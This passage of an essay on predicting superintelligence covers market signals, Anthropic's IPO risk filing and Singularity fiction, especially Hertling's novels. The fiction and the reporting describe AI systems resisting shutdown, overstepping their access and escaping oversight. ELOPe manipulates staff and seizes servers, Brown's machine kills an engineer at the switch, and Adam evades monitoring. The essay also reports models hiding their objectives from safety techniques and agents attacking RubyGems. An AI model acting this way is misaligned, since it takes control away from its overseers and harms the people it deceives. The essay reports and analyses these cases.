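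Some evidence suggests that AI did not cause the increase. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect less growth or to think extreme outcomes, including extinction and an end to scarcity, less likely. It is hard to see why a more capable AI system would have made explosive growth seem less likely, so investors may have been reacting to something the standard model leaves out, such as job losses.

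Share prices offer another test. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AGI, they would pay high prices for companies that own it or supply what it needs, and low prices for companies it could replace. It treats the absence of such prices as support for its very low forecast. Investors have since become much more enthusiastic. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, a record ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

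It is unclear how much of this demand depends on investors expecting superintelligence. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argued that the offering makes sense only to people who believe Anthropic is about to win a race to build superintelligence. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, so an investor who expected Anthropic to become a very large but ordinary software company could also have bought the shares.

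### Warnings to investors

In the operating agreement of its for-profit company, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The agreement also put the company's mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

The warning is close to the mild claim, since something that is difficult to know may still be partly knowable. It also gives investors no reason to expect money to become worthless. If AI made most goods almost free, people might still need money for things that machines cannot make more of, such as land by the sea. But if whoever controlled the AI stopped respecting property, shares and savings accounts might both be worth nothing. OpenAI's investors put in tens of billions of dollars despite the warning,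 and in 2025 the company restructured to give them ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

Anthropic described its own risks at much greater length when it applied to sell shares. Its October 2026 filing was 335 pages long, including 93 pages of risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also stated that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

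American law requires companies to disclose their risks, and a long list helps to protect them if shareholders sue, so the warnings are only weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, while its main business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't.

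Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25%. By the saver's calculation, an investor who accepted those figures would need the shares to pay between 1.11 and 1.33 times as much if humanity survives, to make up for that risk. Investors routinely accept worse odds of losing their money in new companies. But the calculation leaves out the value of the investor's life and everyone else's.

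On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing to add that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company also disclosed spending commitments of about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". Google's cloud service accounts for about $121.3 billion of this.

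Anthropic's warnings of human extinction are consistent with its signing contracts that run into the 2040s. It will have to honour the contracts only if courts, suppliers and money still exist, and in that case it will probably need the computers they cover. The contracts show that it considers this outcome likely enough to prepare for, though it may not consider the others unlikely.

The amendment also reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term agreements. Anthropic says this computing "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments", and it was a major cause of the company's $567 million operating loss. Anthropic has nevertheless committed itself to far more under long-term agreements, which makes sense only if it can forecast at least its demand for computing reasonably well. A company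 that had no idea what it would need in five years would have good reason to pay extra for short agreements.

### What governments can do

Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of an accident at an American nuclear reactor. It passed the Price–Anderson Act, under which the government promised to pay up to $500 million beyond the private cover. Such a scheme could compensate people after a large AI accident, but not after one that killed everybody, so the only useful spending on that risk is on reducing it beforehand.

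How much risk a government should accept depends heavily on σ. Suppose AI would either kill everyone or make everyone permanently richer, and that people value a year of ordinary life at six times what they spend in it. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Increase in consumption | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |

With σ = 1, each tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so a large enough increase could justify almost any risk. With σ = 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, and even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above about 14%. Economists disagree about the value of σ. The calculation also leaves out the lives of future generations, and including them would lower every figure.

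*The Economics of p(doom)*, which works through a fuller version of this problem, also finds that the results are extremely sensitive to how risk-averse people are. Even with σ = 1, the case in the table most favourable to taking risks, it finds that society spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research. It recommends a large and immediate increase because the research is useful only if it succeeds before an AI takeover. This recommendation assumes that research done now can change what happens later, so a government that accepted the strong claim could not justify the increase on those grounds.

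## How novelists write about minds beyond their own

A novelist who sets a story after superintelligence has to describe daily life there, while a government can decide how much to spend on safety research without picturing it. In his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out realistically what technology might do, were perhaps the first to feel the Singularity's effects. He wrote that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their boldest stories millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led them to something unknowable quite soon. Even an empire of a few planets seemed likely to belong to beings who were no longer human.

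This disappointed Vinge, who loved stories on the largest scale. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons* that it was sad because neither he nor his readers were posthuman. In a 2012 lecture he said that the problem affects writers whether or not the Singularity ever happens, because many of their readers think it very likely and object to a supposedly realistic future without it.

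When Vinge later annotated the essay, he mentioned a "bag of tricks" that writers use to deny that superhuman machines are possible or to keep them "at a safe distance from our plots". One trick is a disaster that sets civilisation's technology back. Another is a ban. SF Encyclopedia's example is Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), whose galactic society outlawed artificial intelligence long before the story begins. Writers who want superhuman minds in or near the story have to decide how much a human character could know about them.

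### Changing the laws of nature

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge made superhuman minds physically impossible in most of the galaxy. He divided it into four regions, the Zones of Thought, where different laws of physics allow different levels of intelligence.

| Zone | Location | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galaxy's centre | Almost no intelligence |
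| Slow Zone | Further out, including Earth | Human intelligence, but no true AI and no travel faster than light |
| Beyond | Further out again | AI about as capable as people, and travel faster than light |
| Transcend | The outermost region | Superhuman minds, known as Powers |

The limits affect brains as well as computers, though they harm computers more. Pham Nuwen, one of the main characters, once joined a twenty-ship expedition towards the galaxy's centre that didn't know about the Zones. The other ships disappeared one by one as computers failed and crews made stupid mistakes. Pham remembers "staggering around at about IQ 60" and fiddling with the life-support system, which probably killed the crew. Thousands of years later, a company in the Beyond revives him.

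Most of the story takes place in the Beyond, where people have starships but nobody is godlike. Civilisations that become superintelligent move to the Transcend, and few of the resulting Powers stay in contact for more than five or ten years. The people they leave behind still know a fair amount about them, and there are courses in Applied Theology. The company that revived Pham has a Power nicknamed Old One among its customers and classifies it as a variant of "Type 73", a kind that is rarely malicious. The company can see that Old One is using almost 5% of the company's communications capacity, and roughly what Old One is interested in, but not what it is thinking. This is close to the mild unpredictability claim. A review in Strange Horizons describes the Powers' concerns as "mostly incomprehensible to lesser minds", and the company's partial knowledge of Old One supports the "mostly".

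In the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge describes a superhuman mind from the inside, as researchers accidentally wake an ancient and hostile Power called the Blight. The prologue opens with "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." In the working notes printed with an electronic edition of the novel, Vinge (1992) told himself that he really didn't want to write from the Blight's point of view. He conveys its speed by making each second last as long for the Blight as all the time before it. He warns that its feelings are both more and less than human emotions, then lists them as elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief.

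All the Blight's actions in this scene are easy to follow. It makes sure it will survive, searches itself for a hidden poison and prepares to spread to other stars. These steps would serve almost any goal, so Vinge could show it acting without explaining what it ultimately wants. It also mistakenly lets a ship escape with the one thing that can destroy it. The plot needs this mistake because people would otherwise have no chance. Vinge explains the mistake by blind spots that someone built into the Blight long ago.

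Vinge explained in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that an early draft had a different hero, and that he abandoned it as too weak. Pham gave Vinge a "direct witness" to the nature of the Powers, because Old One uses Pham as its agent and leaves part of its knowledge in his head. But Pham loses awareness while that knowledge is active. When asked what it has been doing, he can give only an outline and admits he doesn't know the details.

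Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, praises the novel for grounding the conventions of space adventure in interesting speculation about physics. Vinge, however, told Blaschke that the Zones were "a very tunable restriction on progress", and told McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". At the climax, Pham extends the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, which destroys the Blight and kills trillions of people. But the Zones reveal nothing about a universe like ours, where no known law stops anyone from building a superhuman mind on Earth.

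The critic John Clute, in an introduction to the 2020 edition, traces Vinge's idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that had always slowed everyone's brains. He thinks that, among the writers then reviving space opera, only Vinge created a galaxy "truly fit for stories to be told within". He also suggests that this galaxy now seems like a dream, because the real world has become much harder to describe.

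Vinge's prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), shows what life would be like if progress had a permanent limit. Its characters live in the Slow Zone and don't know that other Zones exist. They have slow starships and can sleep through long voyages, but after thousands of years of trying they have given up on AI, which they count among the "Failed Dreams". Their machines run on so many layers of old programs that they have a profession called "programmer-archaeologist". Vinge later joked, in a passage he added to his 1993 essay, that programmers in a world without a Singularity would have to cope with hundreds of years of old software.

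The novelist Jo Walton considers the Singularity "completely kooky", but in *A Finite Future* (2011) she argues that Vinge's belief in it improved his fiction. She says he had to find a way round it and so invented an unusual universe, much as the constraints of verse can lead a poet to a memorable line.

### Skipping the event

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) leaves out the Singularity. Its characters own "bobbles", mirrored spheres inside which time stops. Some of them are in bobbles in the twenty-third century when everyone else on Earth disappears. They come out to an empty planet and use the bobbles repeatedly to travel together about 50 million years into the future, collecting enough survivors to start a new community.

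Nobody in the group saw what happened, so they argue about it. One character blames alien invaders, and another thinks people destroyed themselves. The character who left last, and so saw the most advanced technology, suspects humanity became something greater. Vinge hints that this is right but never confirms it.

The survivors have some evidence about the years just before the disappearance. A commenter on Walton's *Murder in deep time* (2009) recalls two couples who entered their bobbles a few months apart. The first spent their life savings on the best equipment available. The second bought supplies at a local shop for what they thought of as a camping trip, and their equipment was far better. The commenter may have some details wrong, but the example shows how people could know that progress was speeding up without knowing where it led.

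The main plot is a murder investigation. Someone arranges for a woman, Marta, to be left outside when the others jump forward in time, and she lives out her life alone on the empty Earth. Walton thinks the diary Marta keeps there is what makes the book worth rereading. A human detective can solve this crime because it has a human motive. Vinge comes closer here to the strong unpredictability claim than in his other novels, but as a result the reader never learns what became of humanity, the largest event in the story.

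### Watching from outside

Other novelists let people see the results of superintelligence but not its thoughts. In *Brain Wave*, for example, everyone's intelligence rises at once, and Anderson follows some characters whose intelligence was so low to begin with that readers can still identify with them.

Charles Stross, a British writer, is probably best known for this approach. In 2004 Slashdot's *The Singularity Blinds Sci-Fi* summarised an article that presented him and Cory Doctorow, both former programmers, as a new kind of guide to the future. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family. During their lives, machines take apart the planets to build a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers that surround the Sun and run on its light. The machines trade under a system called Economics 2.0, which ordinary people cannot take part in. The family members copy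 their minds into computers and come back from the dead, but according to SF Encyclopedia they keep "their essential humanity".

Stross's characters can see what the machines are doing with the planets, which readers might have guessed, since matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. But the characters do not find out what the machines think about. *Damien Broderick paper*, an online discussion of work by the Australian critic Damien Broderick, quotes a reader who considers it obvious that the family's robot cat, Aineko, narrates the whole novel. Aineko becomes far more intelligent than its owners, so on this reading the book is a superhuman mind's simplified account for human readers.

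In Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), the Singularity happened long before the story begins. An AI called the Eschaton appeared on Earth and moved most of the population to planets around other stars. It mostly leaves people alone unless they try to change the past, because that could prevent it from ever existing. The characters understand this rule but little else about the Eschaton. Stross can write about wars and politics between human societies only because he chose a superintelligence that wants very little from them.

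"The Evolution of Human Science" (2000), by the American writer Ted Chiang, is a story of a few pages written as an editorial in a scientific journal. No human scientist has sent the journal any original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Human scientists study what they can of this work by interpreting translated summaries, taking the metahumans' machines apart and observing their laboratories from a distance.

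Chiang presents metahuman science as something people can partly understand but never catch up with, so his human scientists are better off than Vinge's goldfish. The editorial is also a sad story about families. Parents who choose the treatment for an unborn child must then either let the child grow up beyond their understanding or keep the child away from other metahumans, which would make the child suffer. Chiang ends by reminding readers that ordinary human scientists invented the treatment. The editorial form suits this material well, but it leaves no room for characters, and few readers would want a whole novel written that way.

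### Going inside

Chiang had already written a story with a superintelligent protagonist, which the editor John Campbell once told Vinge was impossible. Leon Greco, the narrator of "Understand" (1991), suffers severe brain damage when he nearly drowns under ice. Doctors give him an experimental hormone that regrows his neurons, and he becomes more intelligent with every dose. He escapes from the CIA, which wants to study him, and steals another dose.

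Greco can tell the reader that he learns new subjects almost instantly, reads people's feelings from tiny movements and gains conscious control over his own body. He can also explain that he wants to understand his own mind and find ever larger patterns in everything he knows. He cannot convey the patterns themselves. He finds ordinary languages too limited and begins to design a better one, but he has to describe it in English. Chiang therefore asks readers to believe in most of Greco's insights without seeing them.

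The story works partly because Greco meets an equal. Reynolds, another patient who has become just as intelligent, wants to use his abilities to save the world, while Greco cares mainly about beauty and knowledge and hardly at all about ordinary people. Neither can argue the other out of his goal, as one would expect if intelligence and goals can vary independently. Reynolds finally kills Greco by saying one word, "Understand". It makes Greco's mind assemble memories that Reynolds had secretly planted into a pattern that destroys him. The reader learns the word, the general method and the result, but not enough to reproduce the pattern.

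A reader can follow Greco's fight with Reynolds in Chiang's story by knowing what each side wants and who won, just as a weak chess player can follow a match between champions. The future looks unusually clear to Greco, while the reader finds it strange but never completely unknowable. However, Chiang can show Greco being only as clever as he is able to write him, so he has to assert the rest of Greco's intelligence.

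### Stopping just short

Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) takes place in and around San Diego in about 2025, before any Singularity. Doctors can cure Alzheimer's disease, people go about surrounded by computer-generated images, and a character can appear almost anywhere as a three-dimensional figure. Several characters are trying to stop or conceal a new method of mind control. One of them, Rabbit, appears only as an image. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry notes that Rabbit may be an AI but that Vinge never makes its identity clear.

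The future in Vinge's *Rainbows End* is strange but open to ordinary forecasting. Readers never find out whether the first superhuman mind has already arrived, but they can check the novel's predictions against events. In 2009 Vinge told McCauley he was fairly happy with its record so far, though its ideas were passing from "this is crazy" to "this is blasé" painfully fast. Its prediction of a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2025 did not come true.

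In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers on 96 billion planets and ask the new machine whether there is a God. It answers that now there is. When an engineer leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The story ends there, seconds after the machine starts running, so Brown shows that it will defend itself but doesn't have to explain anything else about it.

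### Whether stories are evidence

The critic Annalee Newitz thinks visions of the Singularity are not strange enough. According to Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010), Newitz objects that these visions repeat old fantasies and assume that technology will solve problems without creating new ones. Boing Boing replies that this may be true of people who treat the Singularity as a scientific prediction or a social project, but not of novels such as *Rainbows End*. Chiang's editorial supports this reply because the technology it describes creates a painful new problem for parents.

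Broderick, who calls the Singularity "the Spike", wrote about its effect on science fiction for many years, including in an essay in *Terrible Angels* (Broderick, 2000) and a later paper that the online discussion quotes. The paper describes technology as a series of S-curves, each steeper than the last, and concludes that there may be no pattern from which to form reasonable expectations, "merely—opacity". Kurzweil started from the same series of S-curves and arrived at exact dates. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Kurzweil was forecasting the total power of computers, while Broderick's examples of what nobody could foresee are individual events (disasters like Chernobyl), which are mostly what novelists need.

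A more basic objection is that fiction shows only what someone can imagine. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) points out that even H. G. Wells could not have predicted the century after 1914. It values science fiction's prophecies as true accounts of "what their creators (and admirers) really think" about human beings. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* complains that films present thinking machines as inevitable simply because computers keep improving. A scriptwriter can make any outcome inevitable, so the films were never evidence that such machines would be built, though rapid progress has since made them much more plausible.

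Successful predictions in fiction are easy to overrate. SF Encyclopedia calls Vinge's story "The Accomplice" (1967) a remarkable piece of prediction, because a character steals computer time to make an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. Vinge told McCauley that the story also contained some extremely embarrassing mistakes. He thought it was typical of science fiction because it mixed "wildly wrong speculations with occasional bull's-eyes".

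Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Novelists also favour futures in which people survive and their choices matter, because it is hard to write a whole novel about a world where everyone dies quickly. Counting the novels in which humanity survives is therefore no way to estimate its real chances.

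*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* uses the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between prophecy, such as a forecast that a typhoon is coming, and technological prediction, such as an account of how to build a shelter that would withstand one. The paper places speculation about the Singularity on the border between the two, because people would create the Singularity but be unable to understand it. Fiction is poor support for prophecies, but it can suggest conditional predictions. Chiang's editorial suggests that if parents can give their children minds far beyond their own, many will no longer be able to talk to them. People can debate this without knowing whether anyone will ever invent such a treatment.

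## William Hertling's Singularity novels

William Hertling, an American programmer, wrote four novels that work as conditional predictions of this kind. In the first, a programmer gives a program that writes persuasive emails the goal of protecting its own project, and Hertling works out what could follow. That novel is set in about 2015, and the others follow at intervals of roughly ten years. Hertling therefore shows the Singularity arriving in stages, whereas Vinge mostly avoided depicting it.

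As a boy, Hertling connected seven phone lines to an Apple computer to build an online chat system. He later helped found the security company Tripwire and led social media strategy at Hewlett-Packard, according to *About*, the biography on his website. In the interview *William Hertling* (Danaylov, 2014), he discussed how Stross's *Accelerando* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had affected him, and how someone challenged him to write a novel.

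### An email program that protects itself

*Avogadro Corp* (2011) takes place at an internet company in Portland, Oregon, that closely resembles Google. David Ryan leads the Email Language Optimization Project, or ELOPe, a program that suggests more persuasive wording for emails. It analyzes what the recipient has written to other people to find wording that is likely to work. The suggestions work even on members of the project team, who know a program has changed the messages they are reading. But ELOPe uses so much computing power that Gary Mitchell, the executive whose servers it runs on, threatens to remove it.

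Ryan cannot make the program run faster in time, so he has it argue for itself. In one night he gives it access to all the company's internal email, with a hidden instruction to alter messages in whatever way helps the project. John Walker, a programmer who co-founded the software company Autodesk, reviews all four novels in Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*. His account and Howitt (2019), *Cyber Canon Book Review*, show how far that instruction leads:

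1. ELOPe rewrites emails about computing resources, and other divisions hand over 5,000 servers.
2. It persuades programmers to connect it to more of the company's systems, so it can read chat messages and listen to phone calls.
3. People who look closely at the project find themselves locked out of their accounts or chasing false leads, and some suffer worse.
4. ELOPe orders major upgrades to the company's floating data centres and puts robots there to guard its machines.
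5. It writes false press releases that manipulate other companies and even countries, and it brings in new revenue to pay for more computers.

Along the way it also redirects company money and moves staff to other jobs, according to Hertling's page for *Avogadro Corp*.

Most of this takes very little technical skill, because ELOPe relies on employees who believe an email from a colleague and have the authority to act on it. Howitt points out that most security professionals have seen human attackers use all the same tricks. Each success makes the next one easier, because more servers and more private messages help ELOPe write better emails. Ryan asked only for help with one project, but money, computers and protection from interference would help with almost any goal.

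Gene Keyes, an employee who distrusts computers, uncovers the scheme. He prints everything because "paper doesn't change", and ELOPe cannot rewrite his printouts. While the building is empty for the company's two-week holiday, he finds one discrepancy after another and takes the evidence to senior managers. Ryan and his colleagues try increasingly drastic ways to shut ELOPe down, but Hertling writes in *My Books* that the software is "always one step ahead of them". ELOPe survives, and by the start of the second novel it has become a mostly benign influence on the world, though few people know it exists. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, presumably with ELOPe's help.

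### A virus that learns to trade

In *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), ELOPe runs its own data centres with Mike Williams, one of its creators. According to a review by the venture capitalist Brad Feld, the two try to prevent anyone from creating another AI. They fail because the person who creates one does so unintentionally.

Leon Tsarev is a high-school student who hopes to study biology. His uncle in Russia writes viruses that let a criminal gang control other people's computers, but the viruses have stopped working well, and the gang threatens both of them. Leon knows little about computer viruses, so he borrows ideas from biological ones. His program copies useful pieces of code from the computers it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. The versions that are best at spreading and defending themselves displace the rest.

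His uncle releases the virus, called the Phage, on 5,000 computers while Leon sleeps. By the time Leon wakes up, it has infected most of the world's phones, vehicles and electronic locks, which now do nothing except run the virus. New York starts to burn because the fire engines cannot move. Everyone can see this disaster, unlike ELOPe's quiet takeover, but the virus is not intelligent at first. Copies of it then begin to work together like the cells of a body, and some of these groups become intelligent.

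In *The Last Firewall*, a collection of blog posts that shares its name with his third novel, Hertling writes that the Phage becomes a civilisation whose members communicate, trade and have reputations. They want to go on living, and some are friendly to people while others are not. People disagree about whether to shut them off or negotiate. ELOPe eventually attacks a data centre in Chicago, and the reviewer Mal Warwick credits it with saving humanity. Late in the plot, every internet router turns out to contain a master password, because Avogadro has spent years giving routers away. The public calls the aftermath the Year of No Internet.

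Leon wrote the rules for how the virus evolves but had no idea that they would lead to a civilisation. This is the closest the series comes to an unforeseeable future, and the surprise begins before the Phage has any intelligence.

### Government by reputation

In *The Last Firewall* (2013), half the population has no job by 2035, but AI has made the economy rich enough to end poverty and pay everyone an income. Many people have implants that connect their brains to the internet. The most powerful AIs, called Class IV, are a thousand times more intelligent than a human. Mike and Leon run the Institute for Applied Ethics, founded after the war with the Phage to keep such AIs in check.

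Every AI must have a licence, and other AIs rate its conduct. The Institute does not try to write good behaviour into each machine. Risingshadow's *The Turing Exception*, a description of the fourth novel, explains that only AIs that are trustworthy and contribute to human society gain more power, which gives them a selfish reason to behave well. Feld (2014), writing about the fourth novel, contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), in which robots must obey three fixed laws. He notes that both arrangements break down.

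The system depends on each AI expecting to lose more than it gains by breaking the rules. Suppose an AI could gain 10 units of some resource by breaking them, but would lose 100 units of future trade and computing power if the others found out. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected loss is 50, so it should obey. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 5, so it should break the rules. It should also break them if it becomes so self-sufficient that it would lose only 15 units by losing every partner, because the expected loss is then 7.5 even at a 50% chance of discovery.

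An AI named Adam, which wants to rule the world, evades the system by cutting itself off from the global network, where other AIs would have seen what it was doing. The first sign of trouble is a series of murders that only Shizoko, a Class IV AI that studies network traffic, recognizes as connected. The Institute sends a team to investigate, but the team stops reporting.

The title refers to Catherine Matthews, a nineteen-year-old with an unusually powerful implant. She, Mike and Leon face an opponent that can out-think humanity and its AI allies combined, and Walker writes that they may have to become more than human to win. Humanity narrowly escapes extinction. Walker also sees a moral problem in the Institute's work, because keeping intelligent beings under permanent control, whatever they want for themselves, is slavery.

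### A war that begins with a forecast

In *The Turing Exception* (2015), the United States responds to Adam by banning all but weak and obedient AI. China joins the ban, but most other countries do not. About 80% of the world economy depends on AI, so the ban causes an economic disaster that kills many people. Millions of people had moved their minds into computers, and those in America stop running because the ban denies them the powerful machines they need. Catherine, who lives in exile on an island off western Canada, smuggles out copies of stranded AIs and people.

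In 2043 an accident with self-copying nanotechnology destroys Miami. Governments then limit every AI in the world to Class II. This takes away most of the intelligence of AIs that remember having it, and more of them turn to XOR, a secret group of AIs that believes the Earth has room for humans or for AIs but not for both. The group is named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

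XOR continually runs simulations to estimate the AIs' chances of survival if they attack people and if they don't. It goes to war when attacking gives them the better chance. If they have a 50% chance of surviving an attack and an 80% chance in peace, they should keep the peace. If people then restrict the AIs' abilities until their chance in peace falls to 40%, they should attack, even though they are no more hostile or powerful than before. The restrictions people adopt for their own safety therefore help cause the war. Anyone who knew how XOR makes decisions could have predicted this.

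The war is very short, and Feld reports that it involves both nuclear weapons and microscopic robots. In the African desert, AIs with plenty of solar power begin turning the ground itself into computers. The AIs no longer negotiate, since people have already crippled them and have little left to offer. Catherine's allies include "an ancient AI long believed dead", according to Bookwire's *The Turing Exception*. Walker only hints at the ending, suggesting that the group must look for a way out beyond the system they are in. He adds that survival sometimes requires forgetting.

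### Dating the future with a spreadsheet

Hertling chose the dates of his novels partly by projecting how fast computers would improve. As a student he grew tired of hearing that streaming video would arrive next year, so he listed every computer he had owned and worked out how fast each feature was improving. In an article on how to predict the future, Hertling (2013) sets out the method in three steps. The first is to calculate a yearly growth rate, and he thinks two machines are enough for this. A 1996 processor performed 541 million instructions per second and a 2011 processor 177,730 million, which is 329 times as many. The fifteenth root of 329 is 1.47, so the yearly growth rate is 47%. The second step is to extend that rate into the future, and the third is to find the year when the hardware will be good enough for a particular invention.

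For streaming video, Hertling assumed a picture of 320 by 200 pixels, one byte per pixel, and 16 pictures a second, which comes to about 8.2 million bits per second. He assumed compression would reduce this to a fifth, or 1.6 million. His spreadsheet showed home connections reaching that speed in 2005, and YouTube appeared in February of that year.

This is an impressive result, but the first YouTube videos needed only about a fifth of the speed he had allowed for. Compression had improved much more than he assumed, so the software he had decided to ignore mattered too. He also counts the music service Napster, which appeared in 1999, among his successes. Hertling dates the spreadsheet to the mid-1990s in the article but to 1998 in an earlier essay, which would mean he forecast Napster about a year ahead.

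He treated human-level AI in the same way, using three estimates of how many instructions per second it would take to simulate a brain. The highest assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, firing up to 10^3 times a second, which makes 10^18. The lowest is one of Kurzweil's, and the middle one is a compromise. His essay, from about 2012, gives the year each would become achievable.

| Number of personal computers | 10^14 instructions per second | 10^16 | 10^18 |
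|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Already possible | 2016 | 2028 |
| 100 | 2016 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 1 | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |

At 47% a year, a hundredfold improvement takes about 12 years, so every step across or down the table adds 12 years. The dates depend much more on the guess about the brain and the number of machines than on the growth rate, the part he measured. He ruled out the top-left corner because nobody had built such an AI. He wrote that strong AI would be "an absolute certainty" by 2052.

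When another speaker at a conference objected that faster computers do not solve the research problems, Hertling replied that the world is full of talented people, and that once enough of them own suitable hardware, somebody will make the invention. He expected a personal computer to match Watson, the IBM machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, by about 2025. He thought hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts would then build their own versions, and AI would "really take off". He accepted that the method cannot be used to predict the idea behind an invention. He doubted, for example, that anyone could have predicted Wikipedia, even knowing how fast internet connections were improving.

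The hardware arrived roughly on time. In 2025 the best graphics card for home computers performed about 100 trillion calculations per second, slightly more than Watson, though at lower precision. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier, made up of about 9,400 linked computers, reached 10^18 calculations per second, six years ahead of his table. But each of those computers is far more powerful than a home computer, and nobody used them to simulate a human brain. AI advanced rapidly when large companies trained neural networks in enormous data centres, and enthusiasts mostly adapted what the companies released.

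His clearest failure was forecasting that manufacturers would make the last hard disk in 2016. He had plotted capacity and expected flash memory to overtake disks. The largest flash drives did overtake the largest disks at about that time, but buyers cared more about price, and disks were still much cheaper for the same amount of storage. Data centres still buy disks in huge numbers.

### The novels' 2015 and 2025

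Hertling writes that everything in the first two books already existed, was being researched, or followed from current trends. The years in which the two books are set have now passed.

| Year | In the novel | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A program rewrites emails to persuade each recipient | Google's new Smart Reply feature suggested a few very short answers |
| 2015 | An internet company runs data centres on barges | Google had applied for a patent on the idea but ran none |
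| 2025 | The law requires cars to brake for pedestrians automatically | The European Union has required automatic braking in all new cars since 2024 |
| 2025 | Pilotless planes carry packages, and Leon and his friends escape in one | Small drones deliver light packages in some places |
| 2025 | A free wireless network covers the country | Most people pay a phone or cable company |
| 2025 | A virus evolves into a civilisation | Companies train AI systems, and no virus has become intelligent |

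The smaller forecasts were fairly accurate, but the table shows that the large ones were not. In the real 2015, AlphaGo beat a professional Go player for the first time, but it could only play Go. A program that could read a company's email, form a plan and carry it out was about a decade away.

Hertling was more accurate about where such a program would come from. ELOPe starts as a statistical analysis of a huge amount of ordinary writing, as do today's language models. These models can now rewrite an email for a particular reader, write software and work for hours without supervision. Some have also acted against other people's computers. In September, Willison (2026) drew attention to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, that May. The attack had gone undisclosed for months,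 and ELOPe likewise acts for some time before anyone at Avogadro understands what it is doing. But the attack fell far short of taking over the staff and budget of the company that built the agents.

The Phage is the least realistic part of the first two books. Researchers had built a virus that assembled itself from pieces of other programs, and Hertling thinks intelligence will eventually evolve in software because evolution works the same way there as in living things. He concedes that it probably could not happen as quickly as it does in the novel. Random changes to a program usually break it, and evolution on Earth took billions of years to get from single cells to minds. Walker praises the speed and thinks many other stories about the Singularity miss it. Both views could be right if the rapid change comes after the mind has evolved. A mind running on billions of machines might change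 the world very fast, even if it took far longer than a night to evolve from a virus.

### Motives that people can follow

Hertling's human characters can say what each AI is after, so they are never in the position of the goldfish to which Vinge compared people after the Singularity. ELOPe protects its project, the Phage wants to live, Adam wants power and XOR wants AIs to survive. When people meet the Phage, they can consider making a deal, which requires each side to know roughly what the other wants.

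The characters usually lack a fact that somebody else has. Mitchell does not know about the hidden instruction. If he had, he could have predicted that ELOPe would seek more servers and obstruct anyone who threatened it, though not which emails it would alter. The Institute understands that an AI might want to escape supervision, but it fails because it cannot see the one that has escaped. In *The Turing Exception*, however, governments could have worked out how AIs would respond to losing most of their intelligence.

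The novels are therefore mainly about surprise and loss of control. Knowing what a superintelligence wants is not enough to stop it, so someone can foresee that Adam will seize power and still be unable to prevent it. This fits the mild unpredictability claim but gives almost no support to the strong claim that nothing can be predicted.

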